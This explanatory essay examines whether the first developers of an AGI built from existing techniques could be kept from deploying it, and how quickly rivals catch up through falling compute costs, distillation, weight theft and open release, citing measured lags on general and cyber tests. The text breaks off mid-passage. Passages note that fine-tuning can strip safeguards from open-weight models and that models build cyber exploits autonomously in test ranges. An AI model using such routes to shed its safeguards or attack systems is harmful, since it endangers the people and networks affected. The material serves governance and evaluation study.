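# Could the first developers of an AGI built with existing techniques be kept from deploying it, and when should its safety be discussed?

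## What does it mean to invent AGI with existing techniques?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The leading AI companies say they aim to build one. Suppose the first developers, whether a company, laboratory or state project, succeed using methods from textbooks and published papers, perhaps newly combined, and a great deal of computing power. Their rivals would have access to the same ideas. One might conclude that nobody could hold back the first developers, or anyone following them, for long, and that people must therefore discuss the safety of such a system before it exists. Whether this conclusion follows depends partly on what counts as an existing technique and what it means to deploy an AGI, both of which are less obvious than they sound.

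### How high the bar is

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Surveys of experts have often used a less strict standard, high-level machine intelligence, which requires a system to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The scale does not measure physical skill or economic value.

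*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to these differences in definition. They matter less for whether the first developers could be kept from deploying it. Under any of these definitions, a system can be close to AGI and already very useful, so "first" has to mean first to reach a particular level of ability, and rivals may be only a little below that level.

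### Training, weights and copies

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by the brain. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on an example, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats this an enormous number of times. Bengio and colleagues divide training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that in post-training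 a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

Compute is the computing power that all this takes. Developers often count it in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The price of a given result falls as chips and algorithms improve. Compute efficiency is the performance that a developer gets per dollar of training compute.

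*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that one training run needs far more compute than one use of the model, but that most AI compute goes to inference (running finished models) because so many copies run at once. A finished model is a very large file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. An organisation that could never have paid to train the model may well be able to afford to run it.

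Most users never handle that file directly. They use a system, which combines a model with other components such as a chat window and filters that block harmful requests. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can do so "in unrestricted ways". The developer's filters run on its own servers and don't apply to downloaded copies, and further training can remove much of the caution that the developer trained into the model.

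A developer can also get some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Bengio and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used the written-out reasoning of its R1 model to fine-tune other models, in one case for a reported $10,000 or so, excluding the cost of pre-training. Some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best in the world. It can bring other models closer to the best one, even if that model's weights are kept private.

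### What "existing techniques" covers

In August 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Shah thought AGI might well arrive "via essentially current techniques". Asked what this meant, he listed deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), gradient descent (the method of small corrections described above) and perhaps reinforcement learning, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He saw no clean line around the list. His test was whether a later observer would point to a moment when the field made a U-turn and did something else entirely. Robert Long, one of the interviewers, suggested a more concrete version, that everything used to build the AGI could roughly be found in current textbooks or conference proceedings, "maybe combined in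 new cool ways". Shah agreed, and added that you also "throw a bunch of compute at it".

Shah had a rough picture of how that could work. Machine learning systems tend to fail on tasks unlike those in their training. He reasoned that a system trained on a wide enough range of tasks would face few unfamiliar ones, and that evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, also worked on creatures facing a very varied world. He put the chance of AGI within two decades at about 50%, and the chance of reaching it in that time with roughly current techniques at 30 to 40%. When an interviewer pointed out that this assumed compute would grow fast enough, Shah conceded that he had no good reason to believe it would, and that he should perhaps lower his numbers a little.

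Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, had described much the same case in 2016. He called it "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that can replicate human behaviour but is built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought one could already write code that might reach superhuman performance given enough computing power and tuning. He put the chance that people would build AGI this way at more than 10%.

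Shah's test, in Long's wording, is whether the methods are in print, while Christiano's is whether the builders learn little about intelligence. A clever training trick that a company never publishes could therefore be prosaic in Christiano's sense and still appear in no textbook. This is close to how the leading companies work now. Their models rest on deep learning, gradient descent and reinforcement learning, all of which are on Shah's list, and the main recent change (training models to write out intermediate steps, then letting them work longer on each problem) extends those methods. These ideas are public, but Bengio and colleagues also find that outsiders know little about how developers build the most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets. The record since 2019 makes an AGI from existing techniques look more likely than it did when Shah gave his odds, though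 the last stretch could still need something new.

### An idea or a pile of resources

The opposite case is an AGI that rests on a single secret insight. In the same interview, Shah described people who expect something like this. They think there is one true learning algorithm that someone could in principle find and write down as code, producing an extremely good AI. Shah leaned towards the economist Robin Hanson's view that intelligence is a messy collection of task-specific tricks.

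If the secret-insight view is right, building AGI depends on one idea. A team that has it may be alone for years, because even a rival with ten times the compute could not build AGI without it. Persuading or stopping that one team might be enough to keep the AGI out of use, at least until somebody else has the same idea. Secrecy would be a serious option, because there would be a specific idea to keep secret.

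With existing techniques the idea is the cheap part, and other things are scarce:

- compute, which means chips, the buildings and electricity to run them, and the money for all of it;
- data, which developers must collect, filter and clean, often with a great deal of human labour;
- engineering skill, including the unpublished know-how that makes a very large training run succeed;
- the trained weights, which embody all of the above and which a thief could copy as a file.

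Other organisations can buy, hire or build the first three, and the argument that the capability would spread rests on this. But governments can count or withhold chips and data centres because they are physical, and a company can restrict access to a file. An AGI made from known methods is harder to keep secret than one made from a hidden insight, but it may in some respects be easier to control, and much depends on which of these differences matters more.

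### The stages of deployment

Deployment means putting a trained system to use. A developer can use the system internally, offer it to selected customers or the public, or publish its weights, and preventing deployment requires something different in each case.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and some to be used only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development, when the system exists but does no work yet. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let the system change code or start new training runs. Preventing internal deployment requires intervening inside the company or stopping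 the training beforehand. It is also the hardest kind of deployment to notice, since no customers, reviewers or journalists see it. When Kwon and Casper wrote, in January 2026, the European Union's AI Act appeared to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. California and New York had laws that mentioned internal use but left key terms undefined, and a federal bill in the United States provided for enforcement only once a system left the company.

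When a developer serves selected customers, the weights normally stay on servers it controls, and customers send in requests. Preventing deployment here means refusing customers access or cutting it off later. The developer can still watch what customers do, but it cannot take back outputs they have already received, and those outputs can be used to train other models through distillation.

Public release uses the same machinery, but many strangers use the system and everyone, including rivals, can see what it can do. A government could require approval before release or order the service shut down afterwards. A shutdown would be possible even if millions of people depended on the service, though it would be disruptive.

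Publishing the weights is the one step that nobody can undo. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. Any effort to prevent deployment therefore has to come before the weights are published.

A rule that works at one stage can therefore have no effect on the others. A ban on public release would not stop an AGI from writing code and designing its successor inside the company that trained it. Even with a ban on internal use, someone could still steal the file of weights.

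In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. 机器之心 counts three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, on charts the company published in December. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

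### Three questions that get run together

The claim that nobody could stop such an AGI from being deployed can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The first developers are a known organisation with an address, staff, investors and data centres, so a government could forbid them to go ahead. They could also decide to hold back. Whether anyone can stop them may well depend on the stage, because a state that can block a product launch may not know what is running inside the laboratory.

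A separate question is whether anyone can stop other developers from building AGI after the first ones do. There are many of these developers, some in other countries and some not yet founded. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developers to others, and the lag is the time another developer needs to match it. Stopping the first developers does not guarantee stopping the rest, because a government might shut down one company and a foreign rival might reach the same point a year later. Conversely, nobody may be able to stop a powerful state from using its own AGI, even if a shortage of chips keeps everyone else years behind.

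When safety must be discussed depends on the other two answers, and especially on how far followers lag behind the first developers. If followers need ten years, people can look at the first AGI, argue about it and agree on rules before there is a second. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which others can prepare defences. If it lasts only a few months, a discussion that starts when the first AGI appears will probably end too late to affect the followers. If nobody can restrain the first developers either, the discussion has to come before the capability. But the case for early discussion does not depend on diffusion being unstoppable. Christiano's own case rests mainly on how long the technical work on safety may take, and it would hold even if the first developers had no rivals.

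## Why would other developers soon be able to build it too?

The claim that nobody could hold an AGI back for long depends on rivals catching up quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that they would. People can't simply decide not to build AGI, he wrote, because "GPUs are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms is constantly being improved and published". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI training.) He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world with its system, five others would be able to as well. He was concerned with catastrophe, but his reasoning about how the capability would spread applies equally to a harmless AGI.

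### The argument step by step

Rob Bensinger, in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, adds that running an AGI does not take a planet-sized computer, and that hardware and software will improve and spread by default. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The first AGI uses methods that other developers know or can work out for themselves.
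2. It needs chips that many organisations own or can buy or rent, and no unique machine.
3. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so reaching the same level of ability costs less every year.
4. Other developers get these improvements too.
5. Many organisations want an AGI and will pay for one once they can afford it.
6. Nobody brings the improvement of chips and algorithms to a stop.

The number of developers able to build an AGI therefore keeps growing. Yudkowsky says that increasingly weak actors, with a shrinking share of the world's computing power, become able to do it. He also thinks that if every large developer held back, this would only delay AGI, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. The conclusion that someone would deploy an AGI also depends on the claim that, among fifty large AI companies able to do so, at least one would. Bensinger considers this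 claim modest and therefore safe.

The argument supports "eventually" much better than "soon", because none of its steps includes a rate. The two-year figure in Yudkowsky's essay is a guess, and elsewhere in the same essay the next developer is six months, one year or three years behind. Estimating the lag requires knowing how fast costs fall and how much of the improvement reaches other people.

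### How the capability reaches a second developer

Some routes pass on knowledge and leave the follower to do its own training:

- independent rebuilding, when another team starts from the same literature and gets to the same place;
- papers that describe what the first developers did;
- staff who change employers and take unpublished know-how with them;
- the bare knowledge that the thing is possible.

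Other routes pass on the finished model or a good part of its ability:

- distillation from the model's outputs;
- theft of the weights;
- publication of the weights by the developer.

Developers now learn less about each other's methods from published papers than they used to. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. It suggests that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who switched companies, and also through leaks and parallel discovery. Yudkowsky's remark that knowledge of algorithms is constantly published was becoming less true of the leading companies within a year of his essay.

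The knowledge that AGI is possible is harder to withhold. Until somebody has built one, anyone considering spending billions of dollars on an attempt faces doubts like Shah's about whether current techniques are enough. Those doubts are gone once people know that an AGI exists. Rivals also learn which general approach worked, and they may be able to estimate how much compute it took from the size of the data centres.

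A follower with a stolen or published model skips most of this and needs only enough chips to run the model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect highly capable models to be openly released if governments keep regulating AI as lightly as they do now. If a model is stolen or published, the lag depends little on the cost of training. That cost affects how long the lag would last if nothing leaked. This case matters most to the diffusion argument, which is that even perfect security would only delay other developers.

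### What falling costs do

Pilz and colleagues describe this case with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in a training run. The price performance of hardware, written f_h, converts that money into a compute budget *b*, the number of operations that the money buys:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then converts the compute budget into performance *p*, a direct measurement such as how accurately a model predicts the next word:

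p = f_a(b)

Putting the second step after the first gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Each year chips do more operations per dollar and algorithms get more out of each operation, so the same *i* gives a higher *p*. Pilz and colleagues call the combined function from *i* to *p* compute efficiency.

The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, so more developers can afford it. This is called the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises every year, and this performance effect benefits everyone, including developers who were already ahead.

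The paper gives an example with three developers, who are a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains a useful ability, Capability X, when its performance passes a certain threshold. At first, none of the three can train such a model. The large investor can after the first improvement in compute efficiency, the company after the second, and the individual after the third. By then, the large investor's models are well past the threshold. Performance rises smoothly in this example, but an ability may appear quite suddenly when performance crosses the threshold, which makes it hard to predict when a given developer will have it.

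For simplicity, the example assumes that budgets stay constant, all developers get the same improvements, and nobody can use a model somebody else trained. The paper later drops all three assumptions.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling nearly fourfold each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said that it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

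### How long until a $10 billion AGI costs $100 million?

Suppose the first AGI takes a $10 billion training run. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, which far more organisations could afford. How long would it take for the cost of training an AGI to fall that far?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3. Together, these cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 3.9 each year. The $10 billion run would cost about $2.6 billion after one year, $660 million after two, $170 million after three, and $100 million after 3.4. In general, if the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln(100)/ln(r) years.

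The answer depends on *r*, and the algorithmic part of *r* is uncertain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern network, put older components back one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the newer components made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even after including everything else they could find in the literature, the total gain for small training runs was less than 100 times, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

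Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The largest change in the period was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. By extrapolating to the compute that leading developers used in 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (individual weights).

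The estimate of 3 times a year may also be too low, because it describes pre-training and developers have since made a lot of progress in post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute in leading training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, but that the best models improve as though it grew more than 30 times a year. Dividing 30 by 4.5 gives about 6.7 times a year from better methods of all kinds.

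| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly fall in cost, with chips improving 1.3 times | Years from $10 billion to $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (upper limit for small runs, Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.0 times | 6.8 |
| 2.1 times (large runs, Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.7 times | 4.6 |
| 3 times (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | 3.9 times | 3.4 |
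| 6.7 times (derived from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 8.7 times | 2.1 |

A range of about two to seven years is wide, but the low end deserves more weight for this question. The slowest rate comes from training runs that a university group could do, which excludes a $100 million run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also gives somewhat higher estimates of algorithmic progress than earlier work, though they are broadly in line with it.

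One result from Gundlach and colleagues is a reason not to treat any of these averages as a forecast. The Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data account for 88% of the gain that they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. An AGI built with existing techniques would already use both. Developers trying to catch up would need new gains of similar size, which may or may not come at the average rate.

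How soon a rival could afford the $10 billion run depends as much on its starting budget as on how fast the cost falls. With the cost falling by a factor of 3.9 a year, a rival with $1 billion to spend would wait 1.7 years, one with $5 billion would wait about six months, and one with $10 billion wouldn't have to wait. The access effect therefore explains how AGI would reach the twentieth or hundredth developer. It explains little about how AGI would reach the second, which probably has as much money as the first and is held up by other things. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading companies were only months apart in late 2025.

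### The leader keeps moving

Because of the performance effect, by the time a follower reaches AGI three years late, the first developers will have advanced beyond it. If they keep spending $10 billion on each run and the follower keeps spending $100 million, the follower will stay 3.4 years behind indefinitely.

In practice, leaders have increased their budgets. If compute grows 4.5 times a year and cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.3, spending grows about 3.5 times a year. After one year, the leader's $10 billion has become $35 billion. A follower still spending $100 million would then need 4.3 years to match the leader's newest run, which puts it most of a year further behind than when the year began. Nobody can keep this up for long, as Pilz and colleagues say of exponential growth in investment generally. There are also signs that the size of the largest runs is no longer all that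 matters. GPT-4 was the first training run above 10^25 operations, in 2023, and growth of 4.5 times a year from there would give nearly 10^27 by 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took far less.

This doesn't weaken the diffusion argument much if the worry is about AGI itself. AGI is a fixed level of ability, and a leader who pulls away doesn't stop others from reaching it. But by the time they do, the first developers would have more advanced systems and could use some of them for defence, for example to find and fix flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. They suggest that in biology, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed.

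The lead could also disappear if the abilities that matter have a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, and extra compute has barely improved them since. Leaders would stop gaining when they reached such a ceiling, and the access effect would bring everyone else up to the same level. Nobody has shown where that ceiling would be for AGI.

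### What money does not buy

The model uses the same function f_a for every developer, though giving each developer its own would be more realistic. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a large training run is a difficult engineering problem and that having the chips does not guarantee a powerful model. Spreading a run over more chips, for instance, creates bottlenecks that leave many of them idle part of the time. Large companies attract many of the best researchers, find improvements first and increasingly keep those improvements to themselves. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and at lower cost than outside customers do. Data could be another barrier if one company came to hold most of what is worth training on.

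If the first developers have unpublished methods that make their training three times as efficient, a follower with the same budget and only public methods would need roughly ten months to make up the difference at the central rate above. A tenfold advantage would last about 20 months. These delays add to the delay from having less money, but they are of the same order as the other delays. They would be longer if the leaders stopped publishing and public methods improved more slowly as a result, since the estimate of 3 times a year comes largely from a period when the leaders published a lot.

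Cheaper compute does not much help a follower that lacks the people to run a very large cluster. It must hire someone who has done it before, or learn by failing. It is unclear how long this takes. Barnett and Scher list among their open research questions how long it would take different actors to produce AI chips domestically, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability.

### AI that speeds up AI research

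All of these estimates assume that people do the research. In a 2023 footnote, Pilz and colleagues speculated that if models became good enough to improve chips and algorithms, the companies with the most compute could run the most automated researchers and use them to get further ahead.

The best current evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and is independent of the companies that make them. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October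 2025.

The measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Any single test of AI models soon becomes too easy to tell the best ones apart, so the method puts many tests and many models on one scale. It gives each model *m* a capability C and each test *b* a difficulty D, and predicts the score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and α says how steeply scores on that test rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should get half of it right. Ho and colleagues fitted the numbers to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. An acceleration shows up as a steeper line.

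*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the trend line for Anthropic's models has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

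Progress was already fast in the earlier period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's doubling is in addition to most of that speedup.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that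 it believes it knows things its rivals don't and could use.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must increase for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress in capability comes from better methods and more compute. If overall progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute does not increase, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, Cotra guesses that the current increase is about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

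The estimate is rough, and the equal weighting of labour and compute is an assumption. But a follower without such models would miss out on a roughly tenfold increase in the speed of its researchers, and it could not easily make up for that by hiring more of them.

Rivals can use most of Anthropic's models for their own research, because Anthropic sells access to them. But its latest internal models are helping only its own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when the calculation included Anthropic's recent internal models. Mowshowitz considers this result consistent with what OpenAI has been saying about its own work, so Anthropic may not be the only company speeding up.

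The effect on the lag depends on whether the follower can speed up too. Suppose a company is six months behind and has similar resources. If its own models speed up its research as soon as they are as good as the leader's were, it goes through the same stages six months later. The second AGI would still arrive six months after the first, but the leader would make a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, in that time, so the first would be much more advanced by then. A company that cannot speed up, perhaps because it lacks the chips to run thousands of copies of a model as researchers, would fall further behind. After a year, the leader would have made two years of progress at the old pace and this company only one, so its lag would have grown from six months to 18.

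Faster research can also bring AGI within reach of smaller developers sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could quickly reduce the compute needed to train a system to a given level. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, from a 3-fold gain each year to a 9-fold gain (3 × 3), the $10 billion AGI would cost $100 million after 1.9 years instead of 3.4. But this only helps followers who learn the new methods. While the company that found them keeps them secret, everyone else waits at least as long as before.

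## How quickly have rivals caught up so far?

If it relied on falling costs alone, a developer with $100 million would have to wait roughly two to seven years to afford an AGI that first cost $10 billion. Large rivals have caught up with leading models much faster, usually within a year and sometimes within weeks. Most of the careful measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and once its weights are published, its developer can no longer control who uses its capabilities.

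### GPT-3 and o1

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, in a paper that gave some detail about the model's design and training data. Meta released an explicit replication, OPT-175B, two years later. Ben Cottier studied the spread of such models in 2022 and concluded that access to compute had been the main obstacle, followed by engineering skill. DeepMind was faster than Meta. It had trained a larger model, Gopher, by December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI's paper, but didn't announce it for another year, so the gap between the two announcements was 19 months.

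DeepSeek needed less time to match o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December, and disclosed little about how it trained either. DeepSeek published R1, with its weights, in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. On Epoch's general capability index, o1 scores 142.8 and an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

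Rivals took longer to copy GPT-3 than o1, even though OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-3. Their starting points probably mattered more than what OpenAI disclosed. Replicating GPT-3 took a far larger training run than most organisations had ever attempted, whereas DeepSeek made R1, its rival to o1, by further training V3, a strong general model it already had. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and the May version of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 in total, so adding the reasoning ability took about a fifth more compute. Several companies could follow quickly if the last step to AGI is a similar addition to models they already have, but they would need longer if it takes a training run ten times larger than any before.

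### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured general ability with its Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

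This rule is generous to the followers. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch redrew its test results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it came out, and the lag kept growing until a better open-weight model appeared.

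The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This also suggests that four months is a low estimate. Epoch gives two more reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The index also leaves out any models that the leading companies keep to themselves, because it covers only those that enough people have been able to test.

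Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average gap of three months and 7 points. The difference between the two estimates is small, but it doesn't support the idea that open-weight models are steadily catching up with the leaders.

### The lag on cyber tests

The most detailed measurements are of offensive cyber ability, meaning how well a model can find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

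AISI matches models by score and then compares their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks need some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. The four-month figure comes from this comparison. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

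The figure of seven months comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and compared how far they got on average. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest models even at its release.

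"Four to seven months" therefore covers one model's results on two kinds of test, and isn't a margin of error around a single estimate. On the longer tests, called cyber ranges, DeepSeek's model was further behind than that figure suggests. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long task. They may still be the better guide for AGI, since most intellectual work consists of long tasks.

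Other estimates for 2026 fall in or near the same range. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored about as well on Epoch's index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) put the lag at about five months in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They judged that both GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected organisations, could build sophisticated cyber exploits autonomously. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the dangers of Z.ai's models, but its figure is close to those of AISI and Epoch.

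These numbers are not quite comparable. AISI measures the lag on the day a follower releases its model, when the lag is shortest. Epoch's general estimate averages over every day, including the weeks before the next open-weight model is released. With the same models and the same standard for catching up, AISI's method would give a shorter lag. A difference of a month or two between their estimates is therefore weak evidence about whether the gap is narrowing.

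### Kimi K3 and its successor

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. They reported that it performed significantly below the leading US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models. It completed one attempt in ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed six and seven in ten. On a separate set of 41 tasks that measured how far a model could get in exploiting known software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

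Kimi K3 was not so far behind in time. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), so a closed rival had nearly matched it within weeks. Kimi K3 succeeded once, about three months after Mythos Preview appeared. The leading models had improved so much in the spring that a follower could be a few months behind them and still score much lower.

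Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it on three new ranges with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi as released, since Kimi refused none of the tasks.

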